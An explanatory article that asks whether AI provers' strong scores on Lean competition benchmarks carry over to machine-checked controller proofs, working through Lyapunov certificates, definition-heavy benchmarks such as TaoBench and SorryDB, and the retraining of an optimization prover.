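# Does progress on competition mathematics in Lean carry over to control-theory proofs?

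## Competition benchmarks in Lean and the parts of a controller proof

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and computes the next command, such as the autopilot in an aircraft or the software that keeps a robot upright. Engineers mostly gain confidence in a controller by simulating and testing it, but this covers only the situations someone thought to try, whereas a mathematical proof covers every state in a stated range. Control theory has had the tools for such proofs since the 1890s, but a complete proof is slow to write and easy to get subtly wrong. Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, catches such errors, and AI systems that write Lean might make the proofs faster to write. However, much of the evidence for these systems' skill comes from mathematics competitions, and a controller proof contains much that no competition problem requires.

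Some proposals for AI safety depend on whether skill at competition proofs carries over to controller proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a plan for what it called a "gatekeeper", under which a powerful AI system, or a controller it had made, would go into service only with a machine-checked proof of safety. The plan has since narrowed. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, judges international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and puts cybersecurity first. Controllers for physical systems remain an aim, but ARIA has cancelled the second funding call it had planned for them, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The £59m programme ends in late 2027, and the call now open on ARIA's *Funded projects* page is for cybersecurity.

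### Lean, its kernel and its library

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. A small trusted program inside Lean, the kernel, checks whether the two match. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. According to *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026), an introduction to Lean for control engineers, a user must trust only the kernel and the match between the formal statement and the claim the user intended.

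Authors usually write proofs as a sequence of tactics, commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. Here is an inequality of the kind that opens many competition solutions, with a complete Lean proof:

```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line states that 2ab is at most a² + b² for all real numbers a and b, and the second line proves it. The proof uses `sq_nonneg`, a theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved results, which states that a square is never negative. Applied to a − b, the theorem gives 0 ≤ a² − 2ab + b², and the tactic `nlinarith` does the remaining arithmetic. The only step that takes thought is choosing which square to give `nlinarith` as a hint.

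Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, as a placeholder that closes any goal. Lean then prints a warning and lists the placeholder among the assumptions on which the theorem depends. It is therefore easy to check that a proof is complete, since the file must contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's three standard axioms. Benchmarks supply a theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be, and the AI system has to replace it with a proof.

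Lean's kernel does not detect a badly chosen statement. Lean defines division by zero to be zero, for example, so a formula that a textbook would call undefined has a value in Lean, and a theorem about it can hold or fail for reasons its author never considered. Vacuous theorems, whose assumptions can never all be true, are a worse problem. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in which an agent gave a valid but worthless proof of a proposition whose hypothesis nothing could satisfy. The kernel would also accept a stability theorem with contradictory assumptions about the machine.

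### miniF2F and PutnamBench

The two main benchmarks have been miniF2F and PutnamBench. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems in algebra, number theory and inequalities, taken from American high-school contests and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). PutnamBench is harder. Its 672 Lean problems come from the Putnam Competition, the main undergraduate contest in North America, where the median score is typically zero out of 120. The subjects include analysis and linear algebra as well as number theory and combinatorics.

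One of the easiest problems in *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is to show that if a and b are integers of at least 2, then ab equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. Once x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 are chosen, automated tactics can finish the proof. OpenAI's GPT-4o found that proof in 2024, but it solved no other Lean problem in the collection in ten attempts. Together, all the methods tested in the paper solved less than 1% of the collection.

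Scores are usually reported as pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows some of the progress from 2024 to autumn 2026.

| System | What it is | miniF2F test set | PutnamBench (Lean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | general model, ten attempts | – | 1 of the problems |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 2025 | competition-trained prover | 92.6% (pass@1024) | 13.0% (pass@184) |
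| Goedel-Architect, June 2026 | general open model in a pipeline, with informal proofs as guidance | 100% | 597 of 672 (pass@4) |
| Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | model trained for Lean | 100% | 587 of 672 (pass@8) |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | system tuned for verifying code | – | 672 of 672 |
| EasyProver, October 2026 | general model in an agent harness | 99.6% | 669 of 672 |

Both benchmarks are now effectively finished. The figures for the two Goedel systems come from *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), and those for Leanstral come from *Leanstral 1.5* (Mistral AI, 2026). The first perfect PutnamBench score in the table is from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, published on 25 August. Asher and colleagues record that by 30 September the official leaderboard had five systems with a score of 672. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Four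 of the five systems were given these answers, while the fifth, Midas Prover, had to find them.

Much of the rise came from the way people now run the models. The competition-trained provers of 2025 mostly wrote a whole proof in one attempt. Newer systems use agentic proving, in which they write part of a proof, read the compiler's errors, search Mathlib, split off helper lemmas and try again. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), the general model GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving 3 of the first 50 PutnamBench problems to solving all 50 as the workflow around it grew more elaborate, and the weaker Kimi K3 went from 1 to 47. Those counts are provisional, but other reported results show the same trend.

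This makes pass@k hard to interpret. Chung and colleagues count one plan of lemmas as a single attempt on PutnamBench, and the system may revise that plan up to sixteen times. Mistral AI held the number of attempts at eight and varied the length of each. Leanstral solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and 587 with four million. A low score on an unfamiliar subject may therefore reflect a small compute budget, and comparisons between subjects mean little unless the budgets are similar.

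The finished proofs are also much longer than the two-line example above. Logical Intelligence's proofs average 924 lines and 18 lemmas, and the longest has 7,598 lines. On average, each problem took about six hours and cost about $74. So length alone is not a reason to expect failure on a controller proof.

The formal statements in these benchmarks have proved less reliable than the proofs. Logical Intelligence's system found 28 PutnamBench problems whose Lean version did not match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. For miniF2F, Asher and colleagues cite a review that found mismatches in more than half of the formal statements. These are short problems that can be checked against a published English original, whereas a theorem about a particular machine has no such original unless an engineer writes one.

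### The four parts of a controller proof

A small example shows what a controller proof contains. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, and suppose that the plant, the physical system under control, changes at exactly the rate commanded, so x' = u, where x' is the rate of change of x and u is the command. The controller computes u = −x³. Plant and controller together form the closed loop, x' = −x³. The claim is that x settles at zero from any starting state. The usual shortcut, replacing the equation with its linear approximation near zero, fails here because the slope of −x³ at zero is zero, so we can't tell from the approximation whether x settles at zero.

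Lyapunov's method replaces the trajectory with an energy-like function of the state. For this loop V(x) = x² works. A full proof then has four parts:

1. **Solutions exist.** From every starting state, x' = −x³ has a solution for all future time.
2. **The certificate theorem holds.** If V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory, the system is stable. This is Lyapunov's theorem.
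3. **The certificate's inequalities hold for this model.** V(x) = x² is positive away from zero, and its rate of change, −2x⁴, is negative away from zero.
4. **The model matches the deployed controller.** The real machine behaves as x' = −x³ describes.

*Existence* needs proof because a solution of a differential equation can reach infinity in finite time. For example, x' = x³ has solutions that do so at time 1/(2x₀²), where x₀ is the starting state. With the sign changed, x' = −x³ has the solution x(t) = x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t), which is finite for every t ≥ 0, and a proof can simply check this formula. Most controllers have no such formula. The standard theorem on differential equations then guarantees a solution only for some short time, and the proof must extend it. For x' = −x³, x² cannot grow while the solution exists, so x stays between −|x₀| and |x₀|, and a solution that stays bounded can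 always continue. The flow, which maps a starting state and a time to the state reached at that time, is defined for all future time only after this step.

Continuous time causes this difficulty. Mejari and colleagues give a discrete-time example in which the next state is a times the present one, with |a| ≤ 1, and show that a trajectory starting between −r and r stays in that interval. In Lean, the trajectory is defined recursively, so its existence needs no separate proof, and the rest is a short induction. Neither the recursive definition nor the induction carries over to a differential equation.

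*The certificate theorem* needs two definitions. The Lie derivative of V is the rate at which V changes along the system's trajectories. By the chain rule, it equals the gradient of V times the right-hand side of the equation, here 2x · (−x³) = −2x⁴, so an engineer can compute it without solving the equation. A Lyapunov function is a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and whose Lie derivative is never positive. If the Lie derivative is strictly negative away from the target, trajectories also converge to the target.

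The proof starts with any distance ε from zero. On the set of states at exactly that distance, V has a smallest value m, which is positive. Because V is continuous and V(0) = 0, there is a smaller distance δ within which V stays below m. For a trajectory that starts within δ to reach distance ε, V would have to rise to at least m. But V starts below m and never rises, so the trajectory stays within ε. For convergence, V falls along the trajectory towards some limit c. If c were positive, the state would remain in a bounded region away from zero, where the Lie derivative is at most some negative number −γ. V would then lose at least γ in every unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible, so c must be zero. This argument covers trajectories that start near zero, but a version of it covers every starting state because x² grows without limit as x does.

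An undergraduate analysis course covers each step. The proof is difficult to write in Lean because it concerns a function known only through its differential equation, and because it must handle compactness, continuity and the order of the quantifiers. But the theorem is the same for every controller, so once someone has proved it and added it to a library, later proofs can cite it in a line.

*The inequalities* change with every controller, and engineers call each one a proof obligation. In Lean the main obligation of the example is:

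```lean
theorem lie_neg (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≠ 0) : -2 * x ^ 4 < 0 := by
  have h : 0 < x ^ 4 := by positivity
  linarith
```

This could be an easy exercise from miniF2F. The statement involves only real numbers, not trajectories or time, and the proof consists of one useful fact followed by automation. Obligations for real machines have the same form, but with more variables and possibly sines, decimal constants or a neural network. SMT solvers, which automatically decide whether a formula over the real numbers can be satisfied, are an established alternative to AI provers for these obligations.

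Safety proofs have the same structure but use a different certificate. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones, chosen so that trajectories cannot cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. If |x| > 1 is unsafe in the example, we can take B(x) = x² − 1, which is positive exactly on the unsafe states. On the boundary, where x² = 1, the Lie derivative of B is −2, so every trajectory there moves inwards and none that starts in the safe region can leave it. The proof again needs a small inequality and a general theorem about trajectories that turns it into a guarantee. Someone also has to find V or B, which language models have begun to attempt.

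A controller with a flawless Lean proof can still fail if *the match with the machine* is poor. A digital controller reads x, computes the command u = −x³ and holds it until the next reading, rather than updating it continuously. With a reading every h seconds, the loop becomes next x = x − hx³. If x² is larger than 2/h, the state overshoots zero and ends up farther from it than before. With h = 0.1 and a starting state of 5, the next states are −7.5 and about 34.7, and the state keeps moving farther from zero even though the theorem about x' = −x³ remains true.

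An author can fix part of this inside Lean by proving the theorem for the sampled loop and showing that the program computes −x³ to within a known rounding error. Whether the motor obeys x' = u has to be measured, since no proof kernel can check it. ARIA accordingly requires the proof certificate to show that a controller *composed with a world model* meets its specification.

The inequalities are the part of a controller proof that most resembles a competition problem. Lyapunov's theorem is closer to a textbook exercise in analysis. PutnamBench also has analysis problems, so the tools overlap, but contest problems have to be short and self-contained, and they seldom ask for a general theorem about every trajectory of every system. Proving that solutions exist depends heavily on Mathlib's coverage of differential equations, which has gaps. Checking that the model matches the machine has no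 counterpart in a competition, where the problem statement is correct by definition.

### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that competition success "transfers" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

The narrowest claim is that a model trained on competition problems works on new subject matter with no further training. Srinivasan and Patawar (2026), in *LAMP*, tested several of these specialised provers on combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols, which Mathlib does not cover. They wrote a small Lean library for the subject and 90 theorems to prove with it. The specialised provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of the theorems. A general model with a planner, access to the new library and repeated compiler feedback proved 96.7%. Some of that gap is due to the extra support, but the general model still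 proved 58.9% without it. The theorems cover three levels of difficulty, so a score near 1% suggests that the specialised provers failed because the definitions were unfamiliar, well before the reasoning became hard.

Other trained systems have moved between subjects more easily. Logical Intelligence tuned its prover for properties of code, and the prover solved every PutnamBench problem. Mistral AI trained Leanstral mainly for mathematics, then used it to check properties of programs in 57 software repositories, where it flagged 47 violations. Eleven of those pointed to genuine bugs, five of them previously unreported. But Leanstral's training also included practice at working in a code repository like a developer, so it is not a clean test of whether training on mathematics alone carries over to code.

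A second claim is that the training method may work on a new subject, given new data, even if the trained model fails there. Code verification offers a rough example. On VERINA, a set of 189 tasks about small programs, existing neural provers solved at most 24.3% with 128 attempts each, according to figures collected in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Goedel-Code-Prover, which was trained for code, solved 68.8% with 32 attempts. It also searches for proofs differently, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement. To apply the method to control theory, somebody must first produce enough control theory in Lean to train on.

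The loosest claim is that general models that are good at competition problems are also good at controller proofs, even without special training. The EasyProver system of Ganguly and colleagues runs on Anthropic's general model Fable 5 with no extra training. It solved 669 PutnamBench problems and settled 597 of 600 conditions from an industrial software verification benchmark. It then proved 52.7% of 2,000 new statements about programs translated from Rust, full of fixed-width arithmetic, loops and possible failures. The time limit was 30 minutes per statement, whereas Logical Intelligence's system averaged six hours per Putnam problem. Some of the unproved statements may also be false, since a language model wrote them. Even so, the drop is large, and statements of this kind have to be proved to show that a controller's program computes what is assumed in the control model.

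This last kind of success is also the hardest to attribute to competition mathematics. General models are trained on analysis textbooks, control papers and a great deal of code as well as contest solutions, and any of these could account for a good proof about a differential equation. The source doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the proof, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to infer progress on controller proofs from a PutnamBench score, because the score could stay perfect whether models improve quickly, slowly or not at all in the subjects that matter for control.

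## Real analysis with unfamiliar definitions: TaoBench

Both the subject and the definitions were new to the specialised provers that failed on combinatorics on words, so their low scores can't show which of the two caused the failures. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *TAOBENCH* by giving provers 150 exercises from *Analysis I*, an undergraduate textbook by Terence Tao, each in two forms. One form uses the Lean definitions that Tao wrote for the book, and the other uses Mathlib's. The mathematics is the same in both, so a difference in scores should come from the definitions.

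### One exercise in two forms

Tao's book builds analysis from the ground up, and so does its Lean companion. It has its own natural numbers, sets, sequences and limits, although Mathlib already has all of these, and some chapters mix the two. Here is an exercise called backwards induction in Tao's form, lightly rewritten and without the definition of addition:

```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
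  | succ : Nat → Nat
instance : LE Nat := ⟨fun k l => ∃ d, l = k + d⟩

theorem backwards_tao (P : Nat → Prop) (N : Nat)
    (step : ∀ k, P (Nat.succ k) → P k) (top : P N) :
    ∀ k ≤ N, P k := by sorry
```

The Mathlib form needs no definitions of its own:

```lean
theorem backwards_mathlib (P : ℕ → Prop) (N : ℕ)
    (step : ∀ k, P (k + 1) → P k) (top : P N) :
    ∀ k ≤ N, P k := by sorry
```

Both versions ask for a proof that if a property P holds for N, and holds for k whenever it holds for k + 1, then it holds for every number up to N. With Mathlib's ℕ, the library has the facts about order that the proof needs, and Lean's automation does the arithmetic. With Tao's `Nat`, k ≤ N means only that N = k + d for some d, and addition is a recursive function that no Mathlib theorem covers. The prover must therefore prove even basic facts, such as that only zero is at most zero. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B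 wrote 64 correct proofs in 128 attempts at the Mathlib version, and none in 128 attempts at Tao's.

Mathlib's form can be the harder one to prove. The squeeze theorem states that a function lying between two others with the same limit has that limit too. Tao defines the limit with ε and δ, as most textbooks do, while Mathlib uses filters, an abstraction that covers every kind of limit at once. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version twice in 128 attempts and never proved Mathlib's. Two successes are thin evidence. The same choice arises in control, however, because stability is also a statement about ε and δ, which an author could write in that form or with filters.

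To build the pairs, Taylor and colleagues had one language model extract the definitions each exercise needs to compile on its own, and another rewrite the exercise in Mathlib's terms. Reviewers experienced in Lean judged 108 pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly so, and corrected the other 11. The equivalence rests on this review rather than on Lean proofs, so a few pairs may differ slightly in difficulty.

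### How far the scores fell

The specialised provers had 128 attempts at each exercise and the general models had eight.

| Model | Attempts | Mathlib form | Tao's form | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.67% | 49.33% | 23 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.67% | 37.33% | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.33% | 41.33% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 54.67% | 38.00% | 17 |
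| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.00% | 22.00% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (general) | 8 | 70.00% | 47.33% | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 (general) | 8 | 64.67% | 52.00% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 8 | 60.67% | 46.00% | 15 |

The specialised provers solved roughly two-fifths fewer exercises when only the definitions changed. Their average success rate fell by about 26 percentage points, from 63% to 38%.

The general models fell less, by 17 points on average, but the two groups are not strictly comparable. Extra attempts can raise a model's two scores by different amounts, so its drop at eight attempts may differ from its drop at 128. DeepSeek-V3.2 also fell about as far as the best specialised prover. A firmer result is that the specialised prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B lost its lead over GPT-5.1 when the definitions changed. It solved 109 exercises in the Mathlib versions to GPT-5.1's 97, but 74 in Tao's form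 to GPT-5.1's 78, even though it had 128 attempts at each exercise in Tao's form and GPT-5.1 had eight.

The number of new definitions made a large difference. On the 35 exercises that need none, the provers averaged 67% in Tao's form and 68% in Mathlib's. On the 34 exercises that need ten or more, they averaged 6% in Tao's form and 53% in Mathlib's. The 53% average in Mathlib's form shows that these exercises are only somewhat harder as mathematics.

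The kind of definition may matter as much as the number of definitions. Set theory supplies 64 of the 150 exercises, and in that chapter the book builds its own sets from axioms. There, the combined success rate across the five sets of prover results in the table falls from 76% to 26% in Tao's form, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall gap. The chapters on real numbers, sequences, series, continuity, derivatives and integrals contain 72 exercises, where the rate falls only from 50% to 44%. The provers did slightly better in Tao's form on the real numbers chapter, but none solved any of the six exercises on series in that form.

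This makes the headline figure a poor estimate for control theory. A control engineer working in Lean would normally keep Mathlib's sets and real numbers and add definitions to them, so the six-point fall in the analysis chapters may be a better estimate. It could still understate the drop for control theory, since some of those exercises may be among the 35 that need no new definitions.

Taylor and colleagues also removed the definitions from the prompt to see whether the provers had been using them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B dropped from 74 solved exercises to 46, and Kimina-Prover from 33 to 30. Most of the exercises they still solved had no special definitions or ones close to Mathlib's, and the proofs often used Mathlib to avoid the reasoning the exercise was meant to test. Every prover solved more exercises with the definitions than without them, so the totals don't support Taylor and colleagues'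 conclusion that unfamiliar definitions in a prompt can be "actively harmful". The provers seem to use a few new definitions reasonably well and to fail when there are many. They also had at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which leaves little room to reprove elementary facts.

### The definitions in a controller proof

Every verified controller brings its own definitions of state, input and model. Even the one-variable loop x' = −x³ needs at least a definition of its trajectories and one of stability, which an author might write like this:

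```lean
def IsTrajectory (x : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → HasDerivAt x (-(x t) ^ 3) t

def Stable : Prop :=
  ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ > (0 : ℝ), ∀ x, IsTrajectory x →
    |x 0| < δ → ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → |x t| < ε
```

The first definition describes a function x whose rate of change at each time t is −x(t)³. The second states that, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to zero stay within that distance of zero. A proof about a real machine must also define several components of state, limits on the input, physical constants, a control law, a sampling period and a safe set. Ten definitions is not many for such a proof. A shared control library can supply the general ones, such as stability, but the model of a particular machine will always be new to the prover.

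The new definitions add more difficulty to some of the four parts of the proof than to others. The inequality −2x⁴ < 0 no longer involves them once someone has unfolded them. The existence of solutions and the certificate theorem are statements about trajectories, so their proofs have to work with the definitions throughout. The match with the machine depends on whether the definitions are the right ones, which TaoBench doesn't measure.

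Definitions in real projects also build on one another. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *VeriSoftBench*, using 500 theorems from Lean projects that verify software. An average theorem there depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from its own project, while a PutnamBench theorem depends on none. Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of the theorems where the longest chain of dependencies had one to three links, and 21% where it had seven or more. Both figures are for the most helpful prompt, which contained the project lemmas that the known proof used directly and the definitions behind them. Over the whole set, Gemini 3 Pro solved 41.0% and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 5.6%. Part of that difference may come from the set-up, because Gemini had up to three rounds of repair with Lean's error messages, while the specialised prover relied on its own built-in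 feedback.

### Unfinished proofs in real projects

For *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected proofs that working Lean authors had left unfinished, rather than textbook exercises, which are tidy and have usually been solved before. They searched 78 public projects, including research formalisations, course materials and software libraries, for `sorry` placeholders and tested AI systems on 1,000 of these gaps. Each task was to fill one gap using the surrounding project's definitions.

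The specialised provers again did badly. With 32 attempts per gap, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B filled 11.3% of the gaps and Kimina-Prover 7.7%. A fixed list of standard Lean tactics, with no language model, filled 8.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, filled 20.5% with 32 independent attempts and 27.9% when it could read Lean's error messages and revise over up to sixteen rounds. When it could also search Mathlib, it filled 30.3%.

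These scores probably understate what the systems could do. An author may have left a false statement behind, so nobody knows how many of the 1,000 gaps have a proof. The checker also rejected any solution that added a separate helper lemma or imported another part of the library, although new definitions often call for helper lemmas. The specialised provers were at a further disadvantage because they were trained on older versions of Lean and on complete theorems rather than gaps inside a proof.

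One of the gaps comes from a project on Brownian motion, a model of continuous random movement. The project defines `IsCadlag`, a property of paths that may jump but are continuous from the right and have a limit from the left. The task was to show that if a path has this property, so does the square of its norm. Goedel-Prover outlined a proof and left every step as `sorry`. Gemini with the search tool cited a Mathlib theorem that does not exist. Without the tool, Gemini split the definition into its two parts and proved each in a line. The proof is easy to get from the definition, and the other two attempts failed because they did not use it.

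Invented theorem names were also a main cause of failure on *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a collection of 200 theorems in mathematical analysis. Specialised provers and general models both struggled to prove them. So a prover that has learned much of Mathlib can still fail by citing theorems that don't exist, even when a project adds no definitions of its own.

### Newer models with tools

The models in these tests date from 2025, and later systems do much better on similar work. VeriSoftBench has an easier subset of 100 theorems, where the prover is also given the earlier lemmas from the same file. On that subset, Gemini 3 Pro solved 65% and Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic, solved 69%. Aleph had reached 94% by May, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026). Without the extra lemmas, Gemini's score on the same theorems fell to 41%, so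 the 94% does not apply to the full set.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), published on 26 November, contains more demanding tasks. Its theorems come from 24 advanced mathematical sources, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability, and were deliberately chosen from material that Mathlib does not cover directly. Experts wrote each statement in Lean, along with the definitions it needed. The AI system then had to write the proof and any missing supporting theory, at a cost of up to $200 per task.

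GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks, or 82%. Almost three-quarters of its solutions introduced new definitions, and 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas rather than in the proofs of the target theorems. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 211, and 59 tasks were not completed by any of the nine models. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models were better in some fields of mathematics than in others. The difficulty of a task depended on how much supporting theory it needed.

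Feedback from Lean accounts for much of this success. On the 230 tasks with a single proof to complete, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% in one attempt without tools and 70.9% when it could run Lean and revise. In a smaller test on 72 tasks, Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and 44 without the Mathlib search tool, but only four when it could not run Lean. The TaoBench gap might therefore be smaller if the provers there could compile and revise their proofs, because an unfamiliar definition is less of an obstacle when a model can try a lemma, see why it fails and write another.

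AutoformBench has no second version of each task in Mathlib's terms, so it can't show whether models still score lower on unfamiliar definitions than on familiar ones. Its high score makes a drop like the one on TaoBench, from 53% to 6%, unlikely for the best general models. But all nine models tested were general ones, so the result supports only the loosest claim about transfer, that models good at competition problems are also good at other proofs. For competition-trained provers used without further training, the evidence is still the large drops on TaoBench and the low scores on real projects. The obvious remedy is to train them further on the new subject.

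## Retraining an olympiad prover for optimization: OptProver

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy on optimization, the mathematics of finding the smallest value of a function. They further trained a prover that had been trained mostly on competition problems, and the share of optimization problems it solved rose from 32% to 55%. Their work is the most direct published test of moving such a prover to an applied subject. Their first attempt, however, made the prover worse, for reasons that matter to anyone who plans to do the same for control theory.

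### The OptBench problems

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, OptBench, from 400 undergraduate-level theorems and lemmas in Optlib, a Lean library for optimization. The 121 "basics" problems concern multivariable calculus, including gradients and Taylor expansions. Another 135 concern convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment between any two of their points, and related tools such as the subgradient, which replaces the slope where a function has a corner. The remaining 144 are steps from proofs about numerical algorithms.

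Many of the problems use definitions that belong to optimization. Here is one of them, lightly rewritten:

```lean
def IsProx (f : E → ℝ) (x p : E) : Prop :=
  ∀ u : E, f p + ‖p - x‖ ^ 2 / 2 ≤ f u + ‖u - x‖ ^ 2 / 2
```

E is a space of vectors, and p is a point that best balances a low value of f against a short distance from x. In one problem, f gains an extra term, a multiple of the squared distance to some third point, and the prover must work out how this condition changes. Once it unfolds the definition, it only has to complete a square and divide by a positive number, both routine in competition algebra. The hard part is getting from the definition to the algebra, as it was on TaoBench, although OptBench keeps Mathlib's real numbers and sets.

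### Scores before retraining

| Prover | Attempts | Basics | Convexity | Algorithm analysis | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 256 proofs | 19.01% | 31.85% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 256 proofs | 19.01% | 32.59% | 8.33% | 19.75% |
| Kimina-Prover-7B | 256 proofs | 10.74% | 16.30% | 5.56% | 10.75% |
| BFS-Prover-V2-7B | 32 searches | 36.36% | 44.44% | 16.67% | 32.00% |

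Li and colleagues retrained BFS-Prover-V2-7B, which writes one tactic at a time, whereas the first three provers write a whole proof at once. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new goal, which the model uses to propose the next tactic. Xin, Zheng and colleagues trained the model at ByteDance on about three million formal statements, mainly high-school competition problems (*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL…*, 2025). It solves 82.4% of miniF2F when results are pooled across repeated searches. On OptBench it solved 32% of the problems overall, but only 24 of the 144 in algorithm analysis, the group closest to control theory.

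"Pass@k" means different things for step-by-step and whole-proof provers, so the scores behind the large advantage that the table also seems to show for working step by step are not directly comparable. One attempt is a single finished script for a whole-proof prover, but an entire search for a step-by-step prover, which proposes several tactics for each of many proof states. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the first version of the system, calculates the budget as the number of searches, times the tactics proposed per state, times the maximum number of states explored. Its main miniF2F result allowed 2,048 × 2 × 600, or about 2.5 million, model calls per problem. OptProver's search proposes four tactics per state, so a single search of 600 states would take up to 2,400 calls. Each call produces only a short tactic, so it takes much less computation than a whole proof,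 but 32 searches could still use more computation than 256 proofs.

Whole-proof provers can beat step-by-step provers when search budgets are small. In *FormalML*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut existing Lean proofs into 4,937 short steps, 2,907 of them from Optlib, and asked provers to fill in each one. The first BFS-Prover, which works step by step, solved 28% of the optimization steps with a budget of 400 tactics, while the best whole-proof provers reached 65% with 32 attempts. These steps were much shorter than most OptBench problems, which suits a prover that can't react to Lean's feedback. Still, the result suggests that the lead of step-by-step proving on OptBench depends partly on a large search budget.

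Yang and colleagues also found that provers ranked differently on optimization than on miniF2F. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 65% of the optimization steps when it wrote Lean directly and 37% when it reasoned at length first, although long reasoning had helped such models in competitions. So even among competition-trained provers, miniF2F scores are a poor predictor of relative performance on optimization.

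### Why textbook proofs made the prover worse

The simplest way to teach a prover a new subject is to fine-tune it on proofs from that subject, which makes it more likely to produce them. Li and colleagues used language models to translate two textbooks into Lean, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* and Tao's *Analysis I*, on which TaoBench is based. The translations yielded about 2,000 theorems and 43,000 training examples, each pairing a proof state with the next tactic. After fine-tuning on these examples, the prover solved fewer OptBench problems than before. The drop was especially large with a single search and after fine-tuning on the *Convex Analysis* proofs, which were closest to the test's subject.

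Those proofs were also the hardest for the model to predict. Perplexity measures this difficulty, and a perplexity of 3 means that predicting the next token is on average as uncertain as choosing among three equally likely options. The *Convex Analysis* proofs had an average perplexity of 3.20 and the *Analysis I* proofs 2.88, compared with 2.61 for successful proofs from the prover's own search. Li and colleagues found that removing the examples with the highest perplexity reduced the damage but did not undo it.

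They blame a mismatch in proof style. Two provers can prove the same theorem in very different ways, and a model trained to imitate one style gets worse at the other. Xin, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a competition problem that defines f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for n < 1000, and asks for a proof that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with one call to Lean's simplifier, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it by working out the values one by one over more than 2,000 lines.

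In a prover that searches, fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to tactics, and therefore which branches the search explores first. Li and colleagues use the term "interactive distribution shift" for the problem that results, in which the model gets better at predicting the new proofs while its own searches get worse. The model also loses learned patterns that worked well on competition problems, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

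Their example of a misleading step comes from this inequality, for positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ:

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0

The inequality holds because every term is at least zero. For any positive s, log s ≤ s − 1. Setting s = v/u gives log(u/v) ≥ 1 − v/u, and multiplying by u gives u log(u/v) ≥ u − v, which is the claim for one term. A prover that keeps each term together can finish the proof in a few lines.

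A tempting alternative is to split the sum in two with a standard Mathlib rule:

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ) + Σ vᵢ ≥ 0

Lean accepts this step, and the second sum is obviously positive, but the first can be negative. With one term and u = v = 1, the first sum is −1 and the second is +1, so the inequality holds only because they cancel. The natural next move is still to try to prove that the first sum is nonnegative. The split goal remains true, and a prover could in principle undo the step, but in practice the search uses up its budget on this false subgoal.

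The way the search ranks its branches makes such steps expensive. Best-first search always explores the branch with the highest score next, and BFS-Prover's score for a branch of L steps is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that step. OptProver sets α to 2. If every step has the same probability p, the score is log p / L, which rises towards zero as the branch gets longer. This helps the search reach long proofs, but it also means that a run of plausible, useless steps moves up the queue as it grows.

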